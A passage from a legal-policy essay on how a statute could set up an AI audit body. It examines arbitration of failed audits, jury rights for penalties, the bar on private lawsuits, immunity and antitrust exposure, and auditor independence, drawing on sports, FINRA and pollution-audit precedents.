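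NCR argued that it could choose a court instead because an aggrieved party "may" obtain arbitration. The magistrate judge thought "may" only let a party drop the matter instead of arbitrating. NCR also argued that the complaint procedure does not cover the sections on a governing body's powers and on colleges' control of their own competitions. The judge replied that NCR could use the procedure to complain about the treatment of its referees. That answers only part of the objection, because NCR was also claiming that USA Rugby had no authority over college rugby.

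Even so, he did not recommend ordering arbitration, because USA Rugby had not shown what gave the court the power to do so. He recommended dismissing the case permanently. On 11 September 2025, Judge Robert Pitman dismissed it but left NCR free to complain to the Committee (Goff 2025, *NCR Lawsuit vs USA Rugby Dismissed*).

The statute therefore kept NCR out of court without sending its dispute to an arbitrator. NCR would first have to complain to the Committee and lose. A developer a few days from launch could not accept that uncertainty. An AI bill should list the disputes that go to arbitration, specify who may start arbitration, and name a court that can make a reluctant party take part.

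It should also deal with related claims under state law. Suppose the body falsely told a developer's customers that the developer's model had failed. Under the Texas court's reasoning, the developer could have to use the statutory process instead of suing for defamation, even if arbitrators had no power to award damages. A hospital should still be able to sue a developer for negligence, because that claim does not depend on whether the body exceeded its powers.

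### Who benefits from choosing the arbitrators

Some of the best evidence on arbitration comes from FINRA's forum for disputes between brokerage customers and firms. The forum is separate from FINRA's disciplinary hearings. Almost every brokerage contract requires customers to use arbitration. FINRA generates a random list of possible arbitrators, each side strikes some names and ranks the rest, and FINRA appoints the person with the best combined rank.

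Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied 4,699 of these cases from 1998 to 2019. They controlled for the allegations, the financial products, the adviser's record, and the place and time of the hearing. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

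Such differences would matter less if both sides were equally good at spotting them, because each would strike the arbitrators who favoured the other. In the 536 cases for which the economists had the full random lists, arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50 per cent more likely to get the job than those who gave above-average awards, which suggests that firms were better at striking names. Firms reportedly keep private rankings of arbitrators. Customers with specialist lawyers got arbitrators whose typical awards were about eight points higher than those of the arbitrators assigned to customers without lawyers.

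The lists let Egan and colleagues compare arbitrators who were available for the same case, so weaker claims can't easily explain why industry-friendly arbitrators were chosen. A 2007 rule change provides another check. When FINRA replaced unlimited strikes with a maximum of four per list, the effect of the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

Arbitrators earn money only when the parties select them, so they also have a reason to avoid upsetting the firms that know their records. Egan and colleagues built a model to estimate how much this matters. In the model, choosing arbitrators without input from either side raises the average award to customers by about $60,000. About 60 per cent of the gain comes from ending the firms' advantage in striking names, and the rest from removing the pressure on all arbitrators to please firms. Doubling arbitrators' pay cuts the average award by $45,000,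 because arbitrators compete harder to be selected. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, so they are less certain than the comparison of arbitrators on the same list.

The industry often argues that a system friendlier to customers would attract frivolous claims. Egan and colleagues estimate that a claim with little merit is worth only $2,150 on average under the current system, before the cost of bringing it. That estimate is a reasonable answer for now, but the figure would rise if awards became more generous. The study compares arbitrators with one another rather than with juries, so it does not show that customers would do better in court.

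For AI audits, the advantage might belong to the recognised body, because it would take part in every arbitration about its tests while each developer would appear only occasionally. But a large developer could hire lawyers who knew the arbitrators well, and when both sides are well informed, arbitrators have a reason to avoid a reputation for favouring either. A hospital arbitrating against a developer would be much more like the brokerage customer, which is another reason not to force the hospital to arbitrate.

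### European limits on arbitration nobody can refuse

International athletes generally have to take disputes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Switzerland. They can ask Switzerland's highest court to overturn a CAS ruling, but only on narrow grounds.

Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, challenged this system after CAS upheld her two-year doping ban. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights found that she had not freely accepted arbitration, since the alternative was to give up professional competition. The court considered CAS independent enough to hear such cases, but found that it had wrongly refused her a public hearing. Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitration and Human Rights* explains that a compulsory tribunal has to meet the fair-hearing requirements of the European Convention on Human Rights.

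Caster Semenya, a South African runner, challenged rules that required her to lower her natural testosterone to compete in women's events. She lost at CAS and then in the Swiss court. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held by 15 votes to 2 that the Swiss court's review had been too limited, according to its press release, *Violation of international athlete’s right to a fair hearing* (2025). Semenya's case needed a "particularly rigorous examination" because a sports body had imposed arbitration on her and her fundamental rights were at stake. The Swiss court did not sufficiently pursue the serious concerns that CAS itself had expressed about the rules. The European judges did not decide whether the testosterone rules were lawful.

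Three weeks later, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about money. The Belgian football club RFC Seraing had sold part of the economic rights in some of its players to an investment company. FIFA, which governs world football, fined the club and barred it from registering new players for several transfer windows. The club argued that FIFA's ban on such deals broke EU law. CAS disagreed, and the Swiss court, which does not treat competition law as one of the basic principles it protects, let the award stand. A Belgian appeal court then treated the award as final.

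The Court of Justice of the European Union said in a press release titled *Football* (2025) that national courts must be able to examine in depth whether an award from compulsory sports arbitration is consistent with the fundamental rules of EU law, and to grant temporary relief while they do so. If FIFA's rules violate competition law or freedom of movement, the courts must be able to award damages and stop the violation. The ruling does not outlaw such arbitration. White & Case's *Court of Justice of the European Union delivers ruling* notes that the judges accepted that it can serve legitimate aims, such as settling disputes uniformly.

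None of these cases binds an American court, and a company's launch date is less serious than Semenya's control over her body. The European Court of Human Rights also considered safeguards even more important when a private organisation imposes arbitration than when a law does. But if a European country copied the American arrangement, its courts would probably have to check whether an award let the audit body break competition law, for example by testing a newcomer more harshly than an established developer.

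### Penalties and the right to a jury

American law also limits who can impose penalties. The SEC fined George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for securities fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment entitled them to a jury, because a suit seeking civil penalties for fraud resembles the cases that common-law courts have long heard.

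The ruling did not concern private arbitration, but the right to a jury would offer little protection if Congress could avoid it by moving the same case from an agency to a private tribunal. Supporters of private discipline can reply that the Seventh Amendment limits the government and that most courts treat FINRA as private. That reply is weaker when a statute forces a company to appear before the tribunal and the government collects the fine.

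An older case gives Congress more freedom to require arbitration. In *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let one pesticide company use another's safety data if it paid compensation. If the companies could not agree on the amount, they had to accept binding arbitration, and a court could review the award only for fraud or misconduct. This is probably the best precedent for arbitrating disputes over AI tests, since Congress would have created both the tests and the right to challenge them. But the pesticide arbitrators set a payment between companies and did not punish anyone.

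In *Eric Smith v. SEC* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit did not decide whether *Jarkesy* limits FINRA, because Smith had failed to raise his jury claim before the SEC. FINRA had ordered him to pay $130,000 in restitution and barred him from associating with its members after he misled investors. Smith's lawyers argued in the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Smith v. SEC and FINRA Petitioners Reply Brief* (2025) that *Jarkesy* rules out the defence that FINRA merely helps the SEC. Ryan (2026) has since raised the same question about the PCAOB and the horseracing authority. The question is serious, though Ryan argued Smith's case and is hardly neutral.

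Appeals courts also disagree about which government penalties need a jury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026). The Third Circuit let the Federal Aviation Administration impose penalties over the transport of hazardous materials, reasoning that detailed technical safety rules have no common-law counterpart. The Fifth Circuit did not let a health agency fine a seller of unauthorised vapes, comparing the case to old lawsuits over bad food and wine. In March 2026 it also told the Federal Trade Commission to take a deceptive advertising case to court, even though the agency had only ordered the company to stop. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case about farm workers' conditions, which could clarify some of this.

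A fine for failing a detailed cyber test resembles the hazardous materials case. Giving auditors a false description of the product looks much more like fraud, so a developer fined for that could have a strong claim to a jury. Keeping a model off the market is closer to refusing a licence than to imposing a fine, but the advertising decision makes it harder to be sure that the Fifth Circuit would find that difference sufficient.

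The safest approach is to let arbitrators impose penalties only if the developer agrees. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could let companies move penalty cases from an agency to federal court. Companies that chose not to move would then have consented to the agency deciding their case. Congress could also follow *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), in which the Supreme Court accepted agency fines that do not bind a company until the government proves its case to a jury. Under that model, the AI body could recommend a fine, and the government would have to sue if the developer refused to pay.

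### Arbitrating the failed cyber test

Suppose the body finishes its internal review of the cyber test on day 34. The reviewers switched the filter on, but the model still broke into the simulated network twice in a hundred attempts, so the body upheld the failing result. The developer says the reviewers installed an old version of the filter, and demands arbitration.

An official has to decide by day 45 whether to keep the model off the market, so the developer should have to file for arbitration within a day. The 30 days that Olympic law allows would be far too long. Arbitration can be very fast when arbitrators are already available. CAS keeps a group of them available during the Olympics and normally aims to rule within 24 hours there, whereas it took a year to decide the Seraing case.

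A suitable panel would consist of a retired judge or experienced arbitrator as chair and two computer security specialists. The supervising agency could prepare a roster, obtain security clearances for everyone on it, and choose panelists from it by lot. It could pay everyone on the roster a fixed retainer, so that nobody's income depended on pleasing the parties. Either side could object to a panelist's conflict of interest but could not reject a panelist just because it disliked them. The roster would have to exclude anyone working for a frontier developer or the audit body, so finding enough specialists would be difficult.

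The panel should be able to order another test, because a run with the right version is more useful than arguments about the filter. A second audit team could run the test after both sides had confirmed the settings. If the agency appointed the panel on day 35, the team could test from day 36 to day 39, the parties could comment on day 40, and the panel could rule on day 41. That would leave the official four days, and the single extension of the waiting period could cover any delay.

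The panel should look at the evidence afresh when deciding whether the reviewers used the correct filter, and give the body's view no special weight. It should defer to the body on technical choices, such as which hacking tools to use, unless the choice was unreasonable or the body had treated another developer differently. The panel should apply any limit the standard sets and should not decide for itself whether two break-ins in a hundred are acceptable, because otherwise each panel could make its own safety policy.

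Open hearings, like those Olympic law requires, could reveal how to attack a network. The panel could hear the sensitive evidence in private but publish its award, including the arbitrators' names, the disputed setting, the result and the reasons. The agency would receive the rest. FINRA publishes its awards, which let Egan and colleagues measure arbitrators' leanings. Publishing the AI awards would let a new developer learn what its larger competitors already knew about the arbitrators on the roster.

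If the correct filter stopped every attack, the panel could cancel the finding of failure and order the body to correct its records. The panel should not be able to order the model's release. The official might have other evidence that the model is dangerous, and a private arbitrator who could overrule the official would raise the same constitutional objection as in the Amtrak case. The official should have to explain any disagreement with the panel's findings of fact, and the developer could challenge the final decision in federal court.

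Arbitration would add cost and several days to an already tight schedule. The supervising agency could probably do without a panel if it had enough specialists to order and judge a second test itself. The panel is much more valuable when the agency is short of experts, because the official might otherwise have little choice but to trust the body's account of its own mistake.

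## No private right of action: what it bars and what it leaves open

An arbitration panel could cancel a wrong finding, but it would not compensate a hospital attacked with the help of a model that should have failed its audit. People seeking compensation usually sue. The last of the four elements, no private right of action, rules out one kind of lawsuit, and careless drafting could accidentally rule out others.

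### What the clause does

If a statute gives no private right of action, nobody can win damages merely by proving that a developer or the audit body broke it. The government can still enforce it, and private parties can still sue under other laws, such as state negligence law.

Three other kinds of clause limit lawsuits. Immunity protects a particular defendant, whatever law the claim rests on. Pre-emption bars state-law claims where federal law displaces state law. A safe harbour limits the liability of a developer that has met a stated standard, as the first version of California's SB 813 would have done.

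| Clause | Suit under the audit law | Negligence suit against the developer | Negligence suit against the audit body |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private right of action | Barred | Open | Open |
| Immunity for the body | Barred against the body | Open | Barred |
| Pre-emption of state safety claims | Unaffected | Barred | Probably barred |
| Safe harbour for developers that pass | Depends on the wording | Barred or harder to win | Open |

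The clause denying a private right of action does the hospital fairly little harm, because its best claim is for negligence. The clause matters more to people whose only complaint is that someone broke the audit law, such as a citizens' group that thinks the body skipped a required test.

### When a statute does not mention private suits

Congress often passes a law without saying whether private people may sue under it. In the 1960s the Supreme Court thought judges should supply whatever remedies a law needed to work. It became stricter in *Cort v. Ash* (1975). A shareholder had tried to sue a company's directors under a criminal law on corporate election spending. The Court refused to allow the suit and set out four questions, listed in FindLaw's *U.S. Supreme Court Jurisprudence on Implied Private Rights of Action*. Did Congress pass the law to protect people like the plaintiff? Did it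 intend to create or deny a private remedy? Would a remedy fit the law's purpose? And do the states traditionally handle such claims?

Critics objected that judges could still create a right to sue that Congress had never intended. From 1979 onwards, the U.S. Supreme Court made Congress's intent the central question. *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) shows how strict that test is. Martha Sandoval had challenged Alabama's decision to give driving tests only in English, relying on a federal regulation against practices with discriminatory effects. The Court ruled 5–4 that she could not sue to enforce the regulation. Congress must intend a private remedy as well as a right, and without that intent judges may not create a remedy, however desirable it would be. A regulation can't create one either. If the agency supervising an AI audit body made a rule entitling developers to a fair test, the rule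 would not by itself let a developer sue.

The Court took the same approach on 11 June 2026 in *FS Credit v. Saba*, a 6–3 decision about investment funds. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds That Section 47(b) of the Investment Company Act* (2026), the majority said it had "sworn off the habit" of implying private rights to sue.

An AI law that did not mention private suits would therefore probably not allow them. Congress still has reasons to state the bar expressly. A drafter can create a right to sue by accident, since the Court has not overruled a 1979 decision in which it found one in a statement that certain contracts "shall be void". An AI bill that declared contracts for unaudited models void could invite the same argument. The three dissenters in *FS Credit* would have read the statute in that case more generously, and a future majority might agree with them.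 An express clause would also spare the courts the kind of argument about what Congress meant that went on for years over the Olympic law.

### The athletes who sued

The 1978 Olympic law did not say whether athletes could sue under it. Jeffrey Michels, a weightlifter, tested positive for excess testosterone in 1983 and received a two-year international suspension. He sued, and on 12 July 1984, two days before the deadline for Olympic rosters, a judge ordered the US Olympic Committee to name him as an alternate.

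The Seventh Circuit dissolved that order on 24 July, five days before the weightlifting began. In *Jeffrey Michels v. United States Olympic Committee* (1984), the judges relied on the law's history. An early version of the bill had contained an athletes' bill of rights with a right to sue in federal court. Congress dropped that provision after schools and colleges objected, so the judges concluded that Congress had considered private suits and rejected them. Judge Richard Posner added that Michels's real dispute was with the international federation, which could have asked Olympic officials to disqualify the whole American team if the Committee had put him on it.

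Brian Oldfield, a shot-putter who had competed professionally, sued for damages over his exclusion from the 1984 trials. His claim failed too, even though awarding damages can't disrupt a competition that has already finished. In *Oldfield v. Athletic Congress* (1985), the Ninth Circuit noted that Congress had expressly let the Committee sue people who misused the Olympic symbols, so Congress knew how to create a right to sue when it wanted one.

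Congress added the express bar in 1998. The same sentence of the U.S. Code lets the Committee move a lawsuit from state to federal court if the case is solely about its duties under the Act. Without the bar, an athlete might have argued that Congress must have wanted people to bring such cases, since it gave federal courts power over them.

The best-known case since then shows that an athlete has to overcome much more than the bar on private suits. Mary Decker Slaney, a champion runner, gave a urine sample in 1996 with a testosterone ratio of 11.6 to 1, against a limit of 6 to 1. She argued that the test was not scientifically valid for women. A US hearing board cleared her, but an international arbitration panel found that she had committed a doping offence. She sued the Committee for breach of contract, negligence and fraud, among other claims.

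In *Mary Decker Slaney v. the International Amateur Athletic Federation* (2001), Slaney accepted that the Olympic law gave her no right to sue, and her state-law claims did not rely on it. The Seventh Circuit nevertheless held that the Committee's "exclusive jurisdiction" over American participation in the Games pre-empted those claims, because all of them really challenged how the Committee decided who could compete. If an AI law gave the audit body exclusive jurisdiction over "all matters" of frontier AI safety, a developer could use similar reasoning against the hospital's negligence claim.

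### Which claims survived

Contract claims have mostly failed when the athlete wanted a place on a team. In 2021 a federal judge dismissed the contract and retaliation claims of Keith Sanderson, whom SafeSport had suspended over sexual misconduct allegations, because he was in effect seeking reinstatement for the Tokyo Games, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olympian Suspended Over Sex Allegations Loses Bid to Go to Tokyo* (2021). A claim that a sports body broke its own rules, like Tonya Harding's, can survive only if the breach is clear, it threatens serious and irreparable harm, and the athlete has used up all internal remedies. The court can then enforce the rules but can't decide the underlying dispute, such as who was right about a drug test.

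Negligence claims over testing have done badly too. A Texas court rejected one from Delisa Walton-Floyd, a runner who said the Committee's drug hotline had wrongly told her that a supplement was allowed. Negligence claims over physical harm have done better. In 2021 USA Gymnastics, the Committee and their insurers agreed to pay $380 million to gymnasts who had suffered sexual abuse.

Ordinary business disputes can still go to court. One judge gave the example of a landlord suing the Committee over its office lease, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *Federal Court Declines to Intercede on Behalf of Fired Coach*. Federal claims have fared better than state ones. In the college rugby case, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas listed earlier suits that had gone ahead, including those over religious discrimination at judo competitions and a karate federation's withdrawal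 of its women's team.

Antitrust cases have had mixed results. In 1989 a federal appeals court threw out a jury verdict for Ron Behagen, a basketball player whose governing body had refused to restore his amateur status a second time. The judges concluded that the body's eligibility decisions were exempt from antitrust law because Congress had wanted one body to control eligibility. In 2000 another appeals court refused that exemption to a Texas soccer association for its rules on indoor arenas. A claim that isn't barred may still be delayed. A promoter of professional matches brought antitrust and racketeering claims against the US Soccer Federation in 2006, and a judge put them on hold until an arbitration finished, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *Court Stays Race Promoter’s Claims, Pending Arbitration* (2007).

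### Immunity for the bodies that regulate brokers

Courts have given FINRA and the stock exchanges absolute immunity from damages for their regulatory work, although no statute expressly grants it. Judges reason that these bodies do work the SEC would otherwise have to do, and that the SEC would be immune.

The protection is very strong. In 1998, a federal appeals court held that Sparta Surgical, a medical company, could not recover damages from FINRA's predecessor for halting trading in its shares during a public offering, even if the regulator had acted capriciously. The immunity has also spread beyond inspections and penalties. In 2011, another appeals court applied it to a claim that the regulator had misled its members about how much money they could receive from the merger that created FINRA.

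The main limit is that the body must be acting as a regulator. An investor who lost money on WorldCom shares sued Nasdaq over advertisements that had promoted the company. In 2007 an appeals court let the suit proceed because advertising is a private business activity. An AI body that sold developers the right to display its seal and advertised the models that carried it could face similar claims.

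A closely supervised AI audit body could therefore receive immunity for its tests even if Congress never mentioned immunity. If Congress wants victims to be able to sue the body, it has to write that into the bill. Congress could also copy a narrower protection from the Olympic law. That law shields SafeSport from defamation suits over its work unless it acted with actual malice, meaning it knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

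### Antitrust suits against standard setters

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, has its own private right of action, with triple damages. A clause barring private suits under the audit law would not affect that right.

In the early 1970s a small company called Hydrolevel was selling a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading manufacturer of these devices was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He and the committee's chairman helped write a letter asking whether a device like Hydrolevel's met the code, and the chairman then wrote the unfavourable reply. The manufacturer's salesmen used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.

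The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The volunteers had used its name, and the society was in the best position to prevent the abuse. An AI audit body that borrowed engineers from developers to interpret its standards would run the same risk.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a proposal to change a widely used private code to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which lost 394 to 390. A jury awarded a plastic-pipe maker $3.8 million in damages, before tripling, and the Supreme Court upheld Allied Tube's liability.

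That award covered only the sales the company lost because the market itself relied on the code. It excluded losses from governments' decisions to adopt the code, because antitrust law generally protects people who lobby a government. For AI, if a public official had to adopt each standard or finding, as the constitutional cases suggest, a company that had rigged the standard could argue that the official caused its rival's losses. Public control makes the private body's power easier to defend but could make an antitrust suit harder to win.

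A 2004 law limits standards organisations' antitrust liability to single damages if they notify the antitrust agencies of their work. It covers voluntary consensus standards, so it might not protect a body whose own staff write compulsory tests.

### The argument for barring private suits

The usual argument for barring private suits is that they would slow audits, make auditors timid, expose secrets and produce inconsistent rulings. Each claim has some truth, but most justify something narrower than a complete bar.

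The premise about delay is strong for suits that try to stop an audit or change its result before release. Michels's case took up much of the summer before the 1984 Games, and a similar suit could last several times as long as a 30-day review. But the hospital's suit would begin after the attack, long after the audit had finished, so it could take up staff time but could not delay that model's release. Congress could prevent most of the delay by forbidding private injunctions during an audit.

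The threat of lawsuits might also make auditors timid. Suppose an auditor wrongly fails a model and the developer loses $1 billion in sales. An AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of having to repay that loss would double the audit's expected cost. Developers know what they have lost and can afford the best lawyers, while people harmed by a wrongly passed model may never learn that the audit went wrong. Fear of being sued would therefore push auditors mostly towards passing models. This is a good reason to bar developers' claims for damages, but a much weaker reason to bar victims' claims, which would push auditors to be stricter.

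A lawsuit could also force the body to hand over its secret tests, which would be worthless if they leaked. Courts often restrict who may read trade secrets, and the government can withhold classified evidence. Those protections are imperfect, since each additional lawyer or expert who sees the tests could leak them. But a complete bar on lawsuits would also keep evidence of careless testing secret, even when that evidence consists of test settings that are safe to disclose.

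A jury in Texas could approve a test that a jury in Ohio condemned. The judges in Slaney's case cited earlier decisions that raised the same concern about inconsistent rulings on athletes. Congress could reduce the problem by sending every suit about the body to a single federal court. It did something similar when it let the Olympic Committee remove certain cases from state courts, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Olympic and Amateur Sports Act Amendments of 1998* (1998).

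The most serious objection to barring private lawsuits is that the public would lose a check on a captured body. Supporters answer that a public agency can enforce the law. ICI (2026), the investment funds' trade group, welcomed the *FS Credit* ruling because Congress had made the SEC the main enforcer, with independent fund directors as a further check.

That case also shows how the arrangement can fail. The law requires funds to give every share equal voting rights, and several funds had adopted rules that limited the votes of large shareholders. A federal appeals court had held that such rules broke the law, but SEC staff had said in 2020 that they would not recommend action against funds whose boards adopted them with reasonable care. Cleary Gottlieb writes that the staff's position settles the matter, at least for now, because investors can't sue under that section. The requirement remains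 in force, and the SEC could still enforce it, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Until it does, the funds can keep their rules.

An AI agency could be just as passive, particularly if it depended on the audit body for expertise. Private suits also reveal information that a body would prefer to keep quiet. In litigation over the gymnastics scandal, the Olympic Committee was asked whether it had a responsibility to protect athletes, and it replied that it "did not have athletes". Answers like that showed Congress and the public how narrowly the Committee understood its job.

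### Other ways to enforce the law

State attorneys general could take over some of this work. The federal law on children's online privacy already lets them sue on behalf of residents of their states, but they must notify the Federal Trade Commission, which can join the case. An AI law could let them sue a developer that deceived its auditors, or ask a court to order the body to run a test the statute requires. They are elected or appointed politicians with limited staff, so they may ignore a technical failure that attracts no public attention. But it is harder for the industry to capture fifty officials from both parties than one agency.

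People harmed by the public official's final decisions can also generally challenge them in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies. This works much better for developers than for everyone else, because a developer whose model the official blocks has an obvious injury, while a hospital that fears a future attack would struggle to show harm. Courts are also reluctant to review an agency's decision not to act. Congress could reduce this imbalance by requiring written reasons whenever the official decides not to block a model and by letting state attorneys general challenge that decision.

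Neither remedy would pay the hospital's costs, but a public compensation fund could. Since 1988 a federal programme has compensated people injured by certain vaccines without making them prove that anyone was careless. A tax on each dose pays for the programme, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. A levy on frontier developers could pay for a similar fund.

Causation would be harder to prove for AI than for vaccines. The vaccine programme lists injuries and the period after vaccination in which each normally appears, so many claimants don't need to prove the link. No such list exists for cyberattacks, and an attacker may have used several models. The developer's logs could help if the attacker used the developer's service, but probably not if he downloaded the model. A single catastrophe could also exhaust the fund. A fund also does nothing to correct the audit body unless the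 law requires an inquiry into the original audit whenever the fund pays a claim. Insurance is another option, though it raises questions about who pays the auditors.

### Four lawsuits

#### The hospital sues the developer of a model that passed

The hospital should be able to sue for negligence, and the developer should be able to show the jury that its model passed the audit. A pass is relevant evidence of care, but even a good audit doesn't test for every danger, and the developer may have learned of a problem after release.

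Congress has to state clearly in an AI law that passing an audit does not displace state claims for injury or property damage. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a catheter that had burst inside him. The Supreme Court held that the federal law on medical devices pre-empted his claims because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter before sale. A year later, the Court let a musician who had lost her arm sue the maker of an approved drug, because the law on drugs had no comparable pre-emption clause. Even if state claims survive, the hospital would have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness led to the attack, which could be difficult when a criminal did the immediate damage.

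#### The hospital sues the audit body

The audit law would bar a claim that the body broke the statute. Even without an immunity clause, a negligence claim could also fail, because a court might give the body the immunity that FINRA has or decide that the body owed the hospital no duty of care.

Courts have disagreed about that duty. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court held a blood banks' association partly liable to a man who had caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984, because the association set the standards that blood banks followed and had resisted a screening test. In a California case, three athletes whose coach had abused them could sue USA Taekwondo but not the Olympic Committee, which had less direct control over the coach. An AI audit body that can keep a model off the market looks more like the blood banks' association, since hospitals and the public rely on its work.

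The best rule would let the hospital recover damages from the body only for dishonest or reckless testing, such as recording a pass for a test that nobody ran. The compensation fund should pay for harm from ordinary mistakes. Developers would fund most of the body's budget, so they would probably pay for any large award through a higher levy. A suit over an honest mistake would therefore mostly move money from careful developers to the victim, which a fund can do faster.

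#### The developer with the failed cyber test sues

Suppose the developer proves that the reviewers installed an old version of the filter, and it wants $1 billion for lost sales. It can't sue under the audit law, and a court would probably treat a negligence claim the way Slaney's was treated, because the claim challenges how the body decides who passes.

The developer should not get damages, because such claims would strongly push auditors towards leniency. It could still use arbitration to correct the finding and ask a federal court to review the official's decision. If the body ignored its own rule on confirming the filter version, and the arbitration panel could not act in time, a court should be able to order a proper test. Denying damages is hard on a developer that did nothing wrong, but a drug company doesn't normally receive them when a regulator wrongly delays its product either.

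#### A rival alleges a biased standard

Suppose employees of two large developers help write a cyber standard that requires a filter users can't remove. A small company that releases its models openly can't meet it, because anyone who downloads a model can strip the filter out. The company says its competitors designed the standard to exclude it.

The standard may still be sensible, since a removable filter offers little protection against a determined attacker. The agency that approves the rules should decide whether the standard is too strict, and the company should be able to ask a court to review that decision. The antitrust claim concerns how the competitors got the standard written. If they hid their interests or packed the committee, the company should be able to seek triple damages from them, even if an official later adopted the standard. If the audit body ignored its own conflict-of-interest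 rules, the company should be able to recover its actual losses from the body, because it was best placed to stop the abuse, as the engineers' society was. The bill would have to preserve both claims expressly, or a court might find the kind of implied exemption that defeated Behagen's antitrust claim.

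## Independence: who governs, pays for and supervises the body

The small company in the last example would sue only after its rivals had shaped the standard. A law can make that influence harder to exert by keeping the audit body independent of the developers and, to some extent, of the politicians who supervise it.

The body's independence depends on its board, funding, staff and handling of information. The board is independent if the companies cannot choose or remove its members, and the members gain nothing from a particular result. The funding is independent if no company can cut it after a bad finding. The staff are independent if they don't need a developer's goodwill to keep their jobs or get their next ones. The body handles information independently if it can obtain evidence and report what it finds without the developer's permission.

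A body can have some of these without the others.

| Body | Board | Money | Staff | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Public members outnumber industry members | Mostly fees from member firms | Its own | Firms that refuse to answer risk expulsion |
| Horseracing authority | Five of nine members from outside the industry | Charges on racing | Its own | Searches and subpoenas |
| Boeing's in-house certification unit | None of its own | Boeing | Boeing employees | Very good access to the aircraft |
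| METR | Its own | Mainly donations | Its own | What developers agree to share |

METR's researchers did not work for OpenAI when they helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI limited their questions and could redact their report. Boeing's engineers, by contrast, could learn almost anything about the aircraft they were certifying, but Boeing set their pay.

### The Gujarat experiment

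The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants and auditors said that plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

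Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants outside the scheme reported paying about 24,000.
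- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings earned more, up to 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, perhaps because very low readings would have looked suspicious. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80 per cent, which would leave roughly 6 per cent of audits. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen them. So the improvement did not come merely from using more honest firms.

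The plants also cut their average emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also give reasons to think the changes depend on one another. A generous fee without repeat measurements would still leave room for bribes, and repeat measurements would do less if plants could go on hiring the most lenient auditors. The old limit of three years per plant had not been enough, which suggests that an AI bill shouldn't rely mainly on rotating auditors.

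### What transfers to five developers

Central payment would be easy to apply to frontier AI audits. A developer could pay its levy to a fund, which could pay the audit team the same amount whatever the team found.

Random assignment would protect independence less well here than in Gujarat. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, so an auditor had little reason to please a plant it hadn't chosen and might never see again. With three audit teams and five developers, each team would audit the same developers every year or two. The teams' engineers would also know that those developers are the best-paying employers in their field. Random assignment doesn't remove that incentive, so a law would need separate limits on moving between auditors and developers.

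Repeat tests could work better for AI models than for factory emissions. Emissions change from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest college repeating the test can get different readings. A second team of AI auditors can test an identical copy of the model with the same settings. But if the second team finds a dangerous ability that the first missed, the first team may have been dishonest or just less skilled, and the law should not punish dishonesty and lack of skill in the same way.

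Paying for accuracy is the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. The colleges there used the same instruments on the same pollutants, and their readings were reasonably close to the truth. If an AI law paid two teams for agreeing with each other, both would have a reason to run the standard tests and skip the unusual ones that might reveal something new. It would be better to pay a team a bonus for finding a dangerous ability that another team can reproduce.

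### Gymnastics: a supervisor that knew and did nothing

Larry Nassar, the team doctor for USA Gymnastics, sexually abused hundreds of girls and women. In December 2018 Joan McPhee and James Dowden of the law firm Ropes & Gray published an investigation into how the abuse had continued for so long. They found that the head of USA Gymnastics had told the chief executive of the US Olympic Committee about the allegations in July 2015. The chief executive told neither his board nor the staff responsible for protecting athletes. Nassar kept seeing patients, and abused dozens more, until the *Indianapolis Star* published accusations against him in September 2016.

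The Committee had the power to discipline USA Gymnastics but habitually deferred to the governing bodies and concentrated on helping them win medals. It also judged itself by success at the Games, which attracted sponsors. A supervisor that depends on the success of those it supervises has a reason not to investigate them closely. An AI law could create the same conflict by giving supervision to an agency that also promotes American AI exports, as parts of the Commerce Department do.

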